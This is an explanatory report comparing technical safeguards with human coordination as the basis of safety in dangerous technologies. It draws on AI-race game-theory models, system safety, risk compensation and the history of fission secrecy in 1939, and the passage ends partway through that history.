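# Human coordination or technical safeguards: what has determined the safety of dangerous technologies

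## The question and how a historical case can answer it

Some technologies can kill many people when they fail or when someone misuses them. They include nuclear weapons, power reactors, airliners, laboratories that handle dangerous germs and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who study these technologies disagree about what keeps them safe. Some emphasize devices, such as locks on weapons, thick buildings around reactors and sealed laboratories. Others think safety depends more on whether states, firms and scientists race each other, hold back or keep their agreements. The answer matters because governments have to decide how much to spend on better devices and how much effort to put into rules and treaties.

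### Two views and a middle one

The classic case for devices comes from Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre of nuclear research. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates his term "technological fix" to 1965. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that social problems exist because many individuals behave badly, so solving one means persuading many people, while a device requires far fewer decisions. He borrowed an example from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, that a safer car will probably cut traffic deaths sooner and more surely than a campaign to teach careful driving. The US CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks workplace remedies on the same reasoning. It puts eliminating the hazard first, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls such as barriers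 and ventilation. Training, work rules and protective clothing come last because they demand continual effort from workers and supervisors.

Those who put coordination first start from the cost of safety measures. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger called safety from human extinction a common good. Everyone benefits from it whoever pays, so each developer spends too little on it. He also described a "ditch of danger", in which an improving system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, creating a huge incentive to release it. On this view, a better safeguard will not help much while each competitor has a reason not to wait for it, and only a limit that also binds its rivals removes that reason.

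A middle view holds that human coordination and technical safeguards depend on each other. Weinberg accepted much of this view. When critics said that somebody must take "positive social action" before a technological fix can work, he agreed and added that technology would provide more time and widen the options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about AI: the effect of technical safeguards "ultimately depends on" the social and governance setting around them. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), older fields of risk management use layers of safeguards and also assign responsibilities for convening and escalation before a crisis.

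### Terms

The two technical terms in the table are common in factories. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, lists interlocks and noise enclosures as engineering controls.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguard | A physical or software feature that makes an accident or misuse less likely or less harmful, whatever the operator's motives | An interlock that stops a machine when someone opens its cover |
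| Containment | The kind of technical safeguard that keeps a hazard inside a boundary | An enclosure that keeps a loud machine's noise away from the workers |
| Coordination | Two or more parties limiting what they do because the others do so too, by custom, agreement, regulation or treaty | Shops in a town that close on Sundays, each because the rest do |
| Racing | Accepting more risk in order to arrive before a rival | Two drivers speeding towards the last parking space |
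| Release pressure | The commercial incentive to ship a product before finishing its safety work | A toy maker selling a new toy for Christmas while the choking tests are still running |
| Researcher restraint | Scientists choosing not to do, or not to publish, work they could do or publish | A locksmith who discovers how to open a common lock and keeps the method to herself |

This report also uses five narrower terms. An arms race is racing between states for military advantage. A moratorium is an agreed, temporary stop to a defined kind of work. A common rule is a single limit that binds every competitor, unlike restraint that one party adopts on its own. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Adoption is the share of operators who install a safeguard and keep it working.

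### Why "which matters more" has no fixed answer

In an example with invented numbers, ten operators each run a dangerous plant that has a 1% chance of an accident in any year. With no protection, the ten together can expect 0.10 accidents a year, or one a decade. If five of them use a device that removes 90% of the risk for its user, the expected number falls to 5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.055 a year. Either a device that removes 99% of the risk or more users would lower it further.

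| Expected accidents a year | Five of ten use the device | All ten use it |
|---|---|---|
| Device removes 90% of the risk | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Device removes 99% of the risk | 0.0505 | 0.001 |

When five of the ten use the old device, giving those five the better one prevents 0.0045 accidents a year, while getting the other five to use the old one prevents 0.045, ten times as many. Once all ten use the old device, adoption can't rise any further, and switching to the better device cuts accidents from 0.010 to 0.001 a year. An adviser who recommends working on adoption and another who recommends working on the device can therefore both be right at different times.

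If there are *N* operators, each with a yearly accident risk *p*, and a share *a* of them adopt a device that removes a fraction *e* of the risk, the expected number of accidents per year is *Np*(1 − *ae*). Because adoption and effectiveness are multiplied, the benefit of a small gain in either is proportional to the current level of the other, and if either is zero, the other prevents no accidents.

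The geneticist Richard Lewontin met the same difficulty in arguments about nature and nurture. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick tells us nothing about who built more of the wall. Statisticians can still measure how much of the variation in a population is associated with each cause, but Lewontin pointed out that the answer depends on the mix of conditions in that population at that time, as it does for the invented plants.

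The shares of a safety benefit credited to different causes can also sum to more than 100%. When all ten operators use the 90% device, they avoid 0.09 accidents a year. Losing either the device or the operators' willingness to use it would bring back all 0.09, so each "explains" 100% of the benefit. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, wrote that the shares of a disease that public health researchers attribute to single risk factors commonly sum to more than 100%. She advised naming a specific intervention and asking what it would change.

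That advice matters here because few interventions change only one term of the formula. Suppose the 99% device is so expensive that one of the five users gives up on it. Expected accidents rise to 0.0604, more than with the inferior device. Clever design can instead raise adoption. According to the CDC, the most effective engineering controls are part of the original equipment, need minimal action from the user and resist tampering. An engineer who builds a guard into every machine at the factory raises adoption without having to persuade the operators, although someone still has to persuade the manufacturer.

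### Three questions for every case

A historical case cannot yield a percentage for devices and a percentage for people. It can answer three narrower questions:

1. Was a working safeguard available at the time?
2. Did the people in charge use it and maintain it?
3. Was there harm that it could not reach?

Availability and use correspond to *e* and *a* in the formula, but harm beyond the device's reach needs an extra term. Suppose each of the ten operators also faces a 0.2% yearly risk of sabotage by an insider, which the device does nothing to prevent. That adds 0.02 accidents a year. If every operator uses the 99% device, the total is 0.021 accidents a year, and sabotage accounts for about 95% of them. However good the device's record, more work on it could prevent only the other 5% or so.

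Whether a safeguard was available depends on the date in question. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, separates knowledge of a risk and its remedies from the legal, political and managerial capacity to impose a remedy. It starts from a dilemma described by the British historian of science David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to choose the right controls; by the time they do, firms and users depend on the technology and resist controls. The article rejects the most pessimistic reading of this dilemma, citing civil aviation and nuclear power as successes despite poor early knowledge. Still, a safeguard that engineers invented after an accident was not available before it, so a fair account must not blame anyone for leaving it out.

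An operator's failure to use a safeguard is not always evidence for the importance of coordination. He may neglect it because a rival is gaining on him, and then a common rule could help. But he may also neglect it because his maintenance staff are careless, even if he has no rival. That is a human failure but not a failure of coordination, and an agreement among competitors would not fix it.

Sometimes no safeguard is adequate, and the only choice left is whether to do the work at all. Not doing it is elimination, the remedy engineers rank first. In a workshop the manager can make that decision, but for a whole technology every capable state, firm or laboratory has to make it, so elimination depends on restraint and treaties.

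### What case evidence can and cannot support

Most of the cases people know are disasters, which are a biased sample because they leave out the many days when a safeguard prevented an accident. In the invented example with five users, about 91% of accidents happen at plants without the device, so a historian who collected only accidents would blame poor adoption. Once all ten operators use the device, every accident happens at a plant that has it, and the same historian would conclude that the device does not work, even though accidents have fallen by more than four-fifths.

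Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, tried to correct for this by studying disasters that had not happened. They asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States "despite close calls", and listed several possible answers: luck, harm that had yet to appear, piecemeal reactions with no learning from one risk to the next, or a deliberate process of protection. Across toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone loss and the greenhouse effect, they found more deliberate protection than they had expected. Their approach is useful, but luck is hard to rule out. If the ten invented operators have no device and their accidents are independent, the chance of a decade without an accident is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If they all have the 90% device, the chance is about 90%, which is only about two and a half times as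 high. Delayed harm is also hard to rule out. Morone and Woodhouse recall that persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate.

Near misses would help, since they are more common than accidents. But a near miss leaves no wreckage and often leads to no inquiry, and the people who saw it may have to admit their own mistake to report it. The number of reports received doesn't show how many near misses went unreported. Civil aviation does better than most fields. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the industry meticulously tracks failures that kill no one. Operators of nuclear plants and other systems that rarely fail need such records more, because most of them will never see a severe accident to learn from.

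Crediting a device with preventing a disaster also requires a claim about what would have happened without it, which no one observed. That claim depends on whether we assume the operators would have carried on as before, been more careful or shut the plant. Levine makes the equivalent point about obesity, which persuasion, gene therapy and liposuction might all reduce, with very different effects on mortality. Experts have to rely on judgement too. In an appendix to her 2019 essay *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on safety for some forty years, explained why the Space Shuttle's software had so few errors, but admitted that people can always explain a success differently and that personal bias is hard to keep out.

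Lessons from one technology may also not apply to another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and has been developed in large part by private actors. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts or a warning, or show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. This is a sensible defence of using old cases to understand mechanisms, such as why operators leave a safeguard switched off, but it gives much less support to copying an institution.

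### The system-safety objection

Leveson also objects, more basically, to the division between devices and people. She treats safety as an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and belongs to no single part. Engineers have traditionally pictured an accident as a chain of failures and tried to make each component more reliable. Her counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software followed its requirements, treated the signals as touchdown, and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked, but the spacecraft crashed because its designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

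Leveson proposes treating safety as a problem of control. Legislators, regulators, company managers, operators and machines form a hierarchy, in which each level sets limits on the one below and needs feedback about whether those limits hold. Interlocks, maintenance routines, insurance policies and laws are all controls in this sense. Accidents often happen when a human or automatic controller acts on a model of the system that no longer matches its actual state.

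*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies these ideas to AI, and one of its examples shows why it can be hard to judge whether the person in charge used a safeguard. In May 2016 a Tesla with its Autopilot feature switched on failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The company stressed that drivers must stay engaged with their hands on the wheel. Federal investigators acknowledged human error but also found that the car's design allowed the driver to disengage for long periods and that the system could not identify a crossing truck. If the safeguard was the driver's attention, he did not use it, but the design had made inattention easy. Dobbe warns that, in hindsight, investigators tend to focus on what the operator did wrong rather than on what seemed reasonable to him in the circumstances.

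The objection rules out dividing the blame for an accident into a technical share and a human share, which Lewontin's mortar had already made doubtful. It is a weaker argument against dividing the remedies. Leveson herself distinguishes control through design from control through working processes and through social means such as regulation, and she credits one of them in particular cases. For example, she attributes the absence of accidental nuclear detonations to very conservative engineering. Someone who can redesign a valve usually cannot negotiate a treaty, so it is still useful to know whether the technical or the human remedy was lacking. But inquiries have to go further. If the operators left a safeguard unused, investigators still need to find out what in its design, in the operators' management or in their market made that the easy thing to do.

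## The arguments for each view and what models of racing show

Pressure from a rival is one reason to leave a safeguard unused. Economists have modelled races for patents since the late 1970s, and newer models add the risk that one competitor's haste causes a disaster for all of them. These models help identify which conditions a claim about racing depends on, but they can't measure the pressure in a real industry because the modeller chooses the payoffs.

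### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the coordination argument as a very simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

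A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams with enmity 1, µ is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of building a successful AI. If one of them lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 56% and its chance of winning without a disaster to about 51%. The other team has the same temptation. They stop cutting at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice. For each small unit of safety it gives up, a team gains *se*/µ from the better odds of winning. It loses 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because it might have won anyway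 and its victory is now less safe. Setting the two equal gives

*s* = µ/(*en*), as long as µ is smaller than *en*; otherwise *s* = 1.

Here *s* = 1.5/(1 × 2) = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. Each team's chance of a successful AI has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, and both would have been better off if neither had cut anything.

The same formula gives a 50% chance of disaster with three teams and 70% with five. The risk rises because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about how safe its victory would be, while a cut in safety improves its odds by as much as before. Lower enmity reduces the risk, and two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose total safety.

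More information also raises the danger in this example. The chance of disaster is 50% when each team knows only its own capability and 52% when both capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops most of its precautions. But extra teams make the race safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When both µ and enmity are low, making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

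The teams in this model choose once and never see each other's choice. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond.

### Pacing, monitoring and trust

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow for this in two papers. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero to full speed. Safety research raises a threshold of safe capability at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of full speed. If the leading firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means always developing at full speed. Under pacing, a leader that is not too far above the threshold waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance together along the threshold.

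The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster would strike firms that race. It also depends on α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

| Hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
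| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing by both firms is not |

When the hazard is low, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, even after allowing for the risk to their own profits, so they have no reason to want an agreement. The public might still want them to slow down, but the firms don't count its losses. When the hazard is in the middle range, both firms would earn more if both paced, but a firm that slows down against a rival that will race regardless only gives up its lead. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

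Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms that pace at nine-tenths of full speed give up little growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a constant hazard of 0.3 moves from the racing-only region to the one where racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. A faster threshold also makes a race less dangerous, which favours racing, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong under their assumptions about how risk grows. However, if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost at full speed. Neither firm in the model decides how much to spend on safety research, so its speed is also an assumption.

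Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a model internally for some time before its rival sees it can build a lead before the rival responds. In the middle range, with an additional upper limit on the hazard, pacing can last only if the delay before the rival sees the model is short enough. An outside evaluator who reported on internal progress would shorten that delay.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a different choice, where stopping is permanent and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past a certain point. Beyond it, even a firm whose rival had stopped would find further progress too risky, so each can stop knowing that the other will follow. If news of a stop is delayed, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the disaster until the news arrives.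 In one numerical example, racing forever becomes a possible equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, though equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

A lack of trust can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, however great the danger. If the rival is too unlikely to be rational, both firms race in every equilibrium and disaster is certain. At medium trust, rational firms can either stop at once or race forever. Faster news about the rival's actions can then make matters worse, because a firm loses little by continuing until it sees its rival stop, and an agreement to stop together breaks down. If news becomes faster still, stopping first eventually becomes worthwhile.

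These results are consistent with the warning about information from Armstrong and colleagues, because they concern a different kind of information. In the Armstrong model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, so they know when to gamble. In the papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm learns whether its rival is holding back. An arms inspector would want to show each side whether its rival is holding back while revealing as little as possible about the rival's strength, though in practice a report on a company's progress reveals both.

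### How much a common rule could achieve

The economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify racing and coordination in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three companies, or labs, during a takeoff period. The period begins when an AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

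Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the exposure at each level. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs, here three, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The prize is a share π = 0.5 of the industry's final value, and κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. The result is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. The discount rate counts three times because each lab weighs only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Under a common rule, the requirement drops to 0.25% because all labs finish together, so none gains a head start, and the whole hazard counts.

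| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race, each spending 5% on safety | 75.0% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace and the others respond | 57% |
| Three labs race, each spending 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| Common rule that may delay completion by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule with 5% spent on safety | 5.8% |
| Common rule with 25% spent on safety | 4.1% |

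In Gan's model, racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, and labs under the unrestricted common rule with 5% spent on safety take 69. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ to produce that behaviour. The 69 months and the low risks follow from those choices, so the rule's apparently much larger effect than that of the extra safety spending depends on them too.

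The unrestricted rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule can delay completion by at most a year, the risk is 47%, not much lower than the 53.6% that racing labs reach by spending more on safety. If safety research were twice as productive, the risk would be lower, at 44%, even with labs racing. Gan's figures therefore compare drastic coordination with moderate safety work, and moderate coordination would reduce the risk much less.

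The results change considerably with the inputs. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. Halving the prize's share of industry value, with κ unchanged, reduces the racing risk to 49%. If Gan starts from a 25% risk under racing, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the possible reduction in risk shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A takeoff that lasts 36 months under racing would last 84 months under the rule and carry a 4% risk. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed racing speed.

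Credit is also hard to divide between causes in Gan's model, because the causes multiply each other. Labs race partly for the prize and partly because each ignores most of the hazard it creates for others. In the main case, removing the competition for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but 39% if it is removed after the other cause. Coordination and safety research also multiply each other. When Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero, a slower takeoff only lengthens exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

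Gan expects the race to continue just as fast under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but no speed limit. He finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace even without a speed limit if they published every capability finding immediately, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals, whom his model leaves out.

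### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The two-team example above ends in much the same way, and so does Gan's race, in which any lab could gain by breaking away from the common pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, only one of four situations is a prisoner's dilemma.

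| Situation | Would both firms rather pace than race? | Can pacing last? | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard | No | No | The firms agree with each other, and any conflict is with the public |
| Middle hazard, progress visible | Yes | Yes, but so can racing | Each firm needs confidence in the other |
| Middle hazard, progress hidden for long | Yes | No | Close to a prisoner's dilemma |
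| High hazard, progress visible | Yes | Yes | Even a firm facing a racer gains by slowing for a while |

In the second situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, each side is willing to hold back as long as it expects the other to. Talks, public commitments and timely information may be enough. They are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would break the agreement even if it trusted the other completely. Something has to change the payoffs, such as inspections that expose cheating early or trade sanctions that make it unprofitable.

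In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that coordination is as hard as most people assume. She points to four heads of AI companies, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who warn of the danger of AI while continuing to build it. She asks what would stop four such powerful and capable people from arranging a mutual pause if they decided they wanted one, and why anyone assumes that China's leader would not respond to reason or incentives.

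Some public remarks by AI executives fit Grace's view. Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. If both men meant what they said, they are describing an assurance game, and Grace is right that the obstacle is smaller than talk of an inevitable race suggests. But a chief executive gives up nothing by favouring a pause he doesn't expect to happen. Grace also leaves the details of verification to the people she thinks could work them out. Those details are decisive in the models, because even firms that would both prefer a slower pace cannot sustain it if a company can conceal its progress for long enough.

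### A race in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 units and Safe earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end received 100 units, and tied players split them.

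A player's risk of a setback also rose in proportion to their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned. In the 90% group, two players could expect to earn 59 units each if both always chose Safe, but only 6.8 if both always chose Unsafe. Participants in that group still chose Unsafe often.

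The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. They had expected players to choose Unsafe less often under a 90% maximum than under 60%, and had expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect of race position was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). A simulation that mixed players who copy their rival's last move with players who always play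 the same way roughly reproduced the differences between the groups.

These findings came from an exploratory search, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The researchers also warn that the findings don't establish causes, since each move depends on everything both players did before. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the models one competitor's disaster harms all. The results suggest that unsafe choices can spread through imitation or self-defence among people who have no special liking for risk. This gives some support to the case for coordination, though the game was short and the stakes were small.

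### The case for safeguards

Someone who puts engineering first can accept all of this and draw the opposite lesson. The same models show that an agreement survives only if the parties notice cheating quickly, trust each other to be rational and include every serious competitor. When a single lab in Gan's model slows to the coordinated pace, it achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that binding all three labs to that pace would bring. If all three only promise to keep that pace, each gains by breaking the promise. By contrast, a pressure valve in a factory opens whether or not the owner trusts his competitors, and it keeps working after a government changes or a treaty collapses.

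Safety measures that put a team at little disadvantage can also remove the reason to race by cutting safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, µ represents how much capability counts compared with corner-cutting. With two teams at full enmity, the risk of disaster is 25% when µ is 1.5 and zero when µ is 2. At the higher value, the teams are just as hostile and have agreed on nothing, but cutting safety no longer improves their odds of winning enough to justify the danger. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines µ, though they suggested directing research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. An engineer can also remove the reason to cut safety by finding a way to make a system safer without slowing it down, because a team that adopts it gives up no advantage to its rivals.

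This argument is strongest when a safeguard protects its owner from his own accidents. A factory owner with a good valve is safer even if every other factory lacks one. In the models of AI racing, a disaster at one company ruins the rest, so even the most careful company is exposed to the least careful, and all of them need the safeguard. Competitors may install it voluntarily if it takes little time or money, but otherwise someone has to make them.

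### When safer technology invites more risk

People may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. The best-known evidence comes from cars. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) examined the safety devices that American law had begun to require. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset virtually all of this benefit, and some of his data suggested fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians. Later evidence has been more favourable to the devices. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, although by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted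 drivers became more careless.

Competitors have an additional reason to use up a safety gain, because they can turn it into speed. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. But they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the higher levels of productivity that Gan tries, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, so most of it remains. When all labs have to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they also race harder, putting all the rest into capability research, but the risk still falls by more than 20 percentage points.

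In the pacing model, a safeguard can make the outcome worse, because Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower hazard favours racing. In the numerical example with limits of 0.5 and 1.0, suppose a new safeguard cuts the constant hazard of racing by two-thirds, from 1.2 to 0.4. Before the safeguard, two firms starting level could keep pace with safety research and run no risk. Afterwards they race and never stop, so disaster eventually occurs.

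In the same model, the opposite happens when the safety threshold, the level of capability that firms can reach safely, rises faster. Firms that wait for it to rise then give up less, whereas making it less dangerous to run ahead of safety knowledge gives firms more reason to do so. The objection that safety work merely encourages recklessness therefore applies to only some safety work, and a funder who pays for a partial remedy should ask what competitors will do with it.

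### Technologies that anyone could use

So far, everyone has had something to lose from a disaster, and competitors have been few enough to monitor. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what happens without those conditions. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. In his main hypothetical example, physicists in the 1930s find an easy way to release nuclear energy with only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Anyone with a grudge could then destroy a city.

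Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has limited means of solving global problems together, and people have very varied motives. Bostrom thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is no "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, though he didn't claim to have shown that one exists.

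An invented example shows why such a technology would be hard to control. Suppose ten million people can build a weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The world can then expect ten attacks a year. If a treaty, a moral campaign or better policing stops nine out of ten attacks, one a year still happens. If only ten states could build the weapon, each with the same chance of using it, the world could expect one attack every 100,000 years. Agreements among governments help only if governments can also control what their citizens do.

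Safeguards face a similar difficulty when the user intends harm. An airline wants its aircraft to land safely, but an attacker will remove any lock he can reach. A useful safeguard would have to be out of his reach, such as a limit on the supply of a rare material or a defence that protects the victims. In Bostrom's example the materials are in every household, so limiting their supply would not work. Bostrom instead considers slowing or redirecting dangerous research, changing people's motives, strengthening global governance and expanding preventive policing. He recognizes that policing effective enough to stop every attacker could require surveillance of almost everyone and could serve a tyrant.

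Nuclear bombs have so far been hard to make because they need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants, and governments can guard the material. This physical obstacle has limited the number of possible attackers without relying on anyone's good will. The physicists who began studying fission in 1939 did not yet know how large the obstacle would be.

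## Scientists who agreed to hold back: fission in 1939 and recombinant DNA in 1974

In January 1939, physicists in Europe and America learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. This process, fission, releases energy, and a few physicists saw that it might lead to a bomb. No device could protect people from such a bomb, so these physicists asked their colleagues not to publish the key results. They failed in 1939 but succeeded in 1940, after war had begun. In 1974, biologists asked each other to postpone experiments that combined genes from different species. They succeeded at the first attempt, then built safeguards that allowed most of the work to resume.

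### A request to Paris

Fission could lead to a bomb only if a splitting nucleus released neutrons and, on average, more than one of them split another nucleus. Physicists call this a chain reaction. If each fission caused exactly two more, one fission would lead to about 10²⁴ after eighty rounds, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The number of neutrons released per fission was therefore one of the first things anyone trying to build a bomb would need to know.

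The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a reaction since 1933. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. Szilard was unemployed in New York when he heard about fission. He took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for one.

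On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of nuclear physicists in Paris. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. His actual request, preserved in their correspondence, was much weaker. He wrote that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to act but had reached no conclusion, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

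The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to wait. When the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to do the same, because they could read his results while withholding their own.

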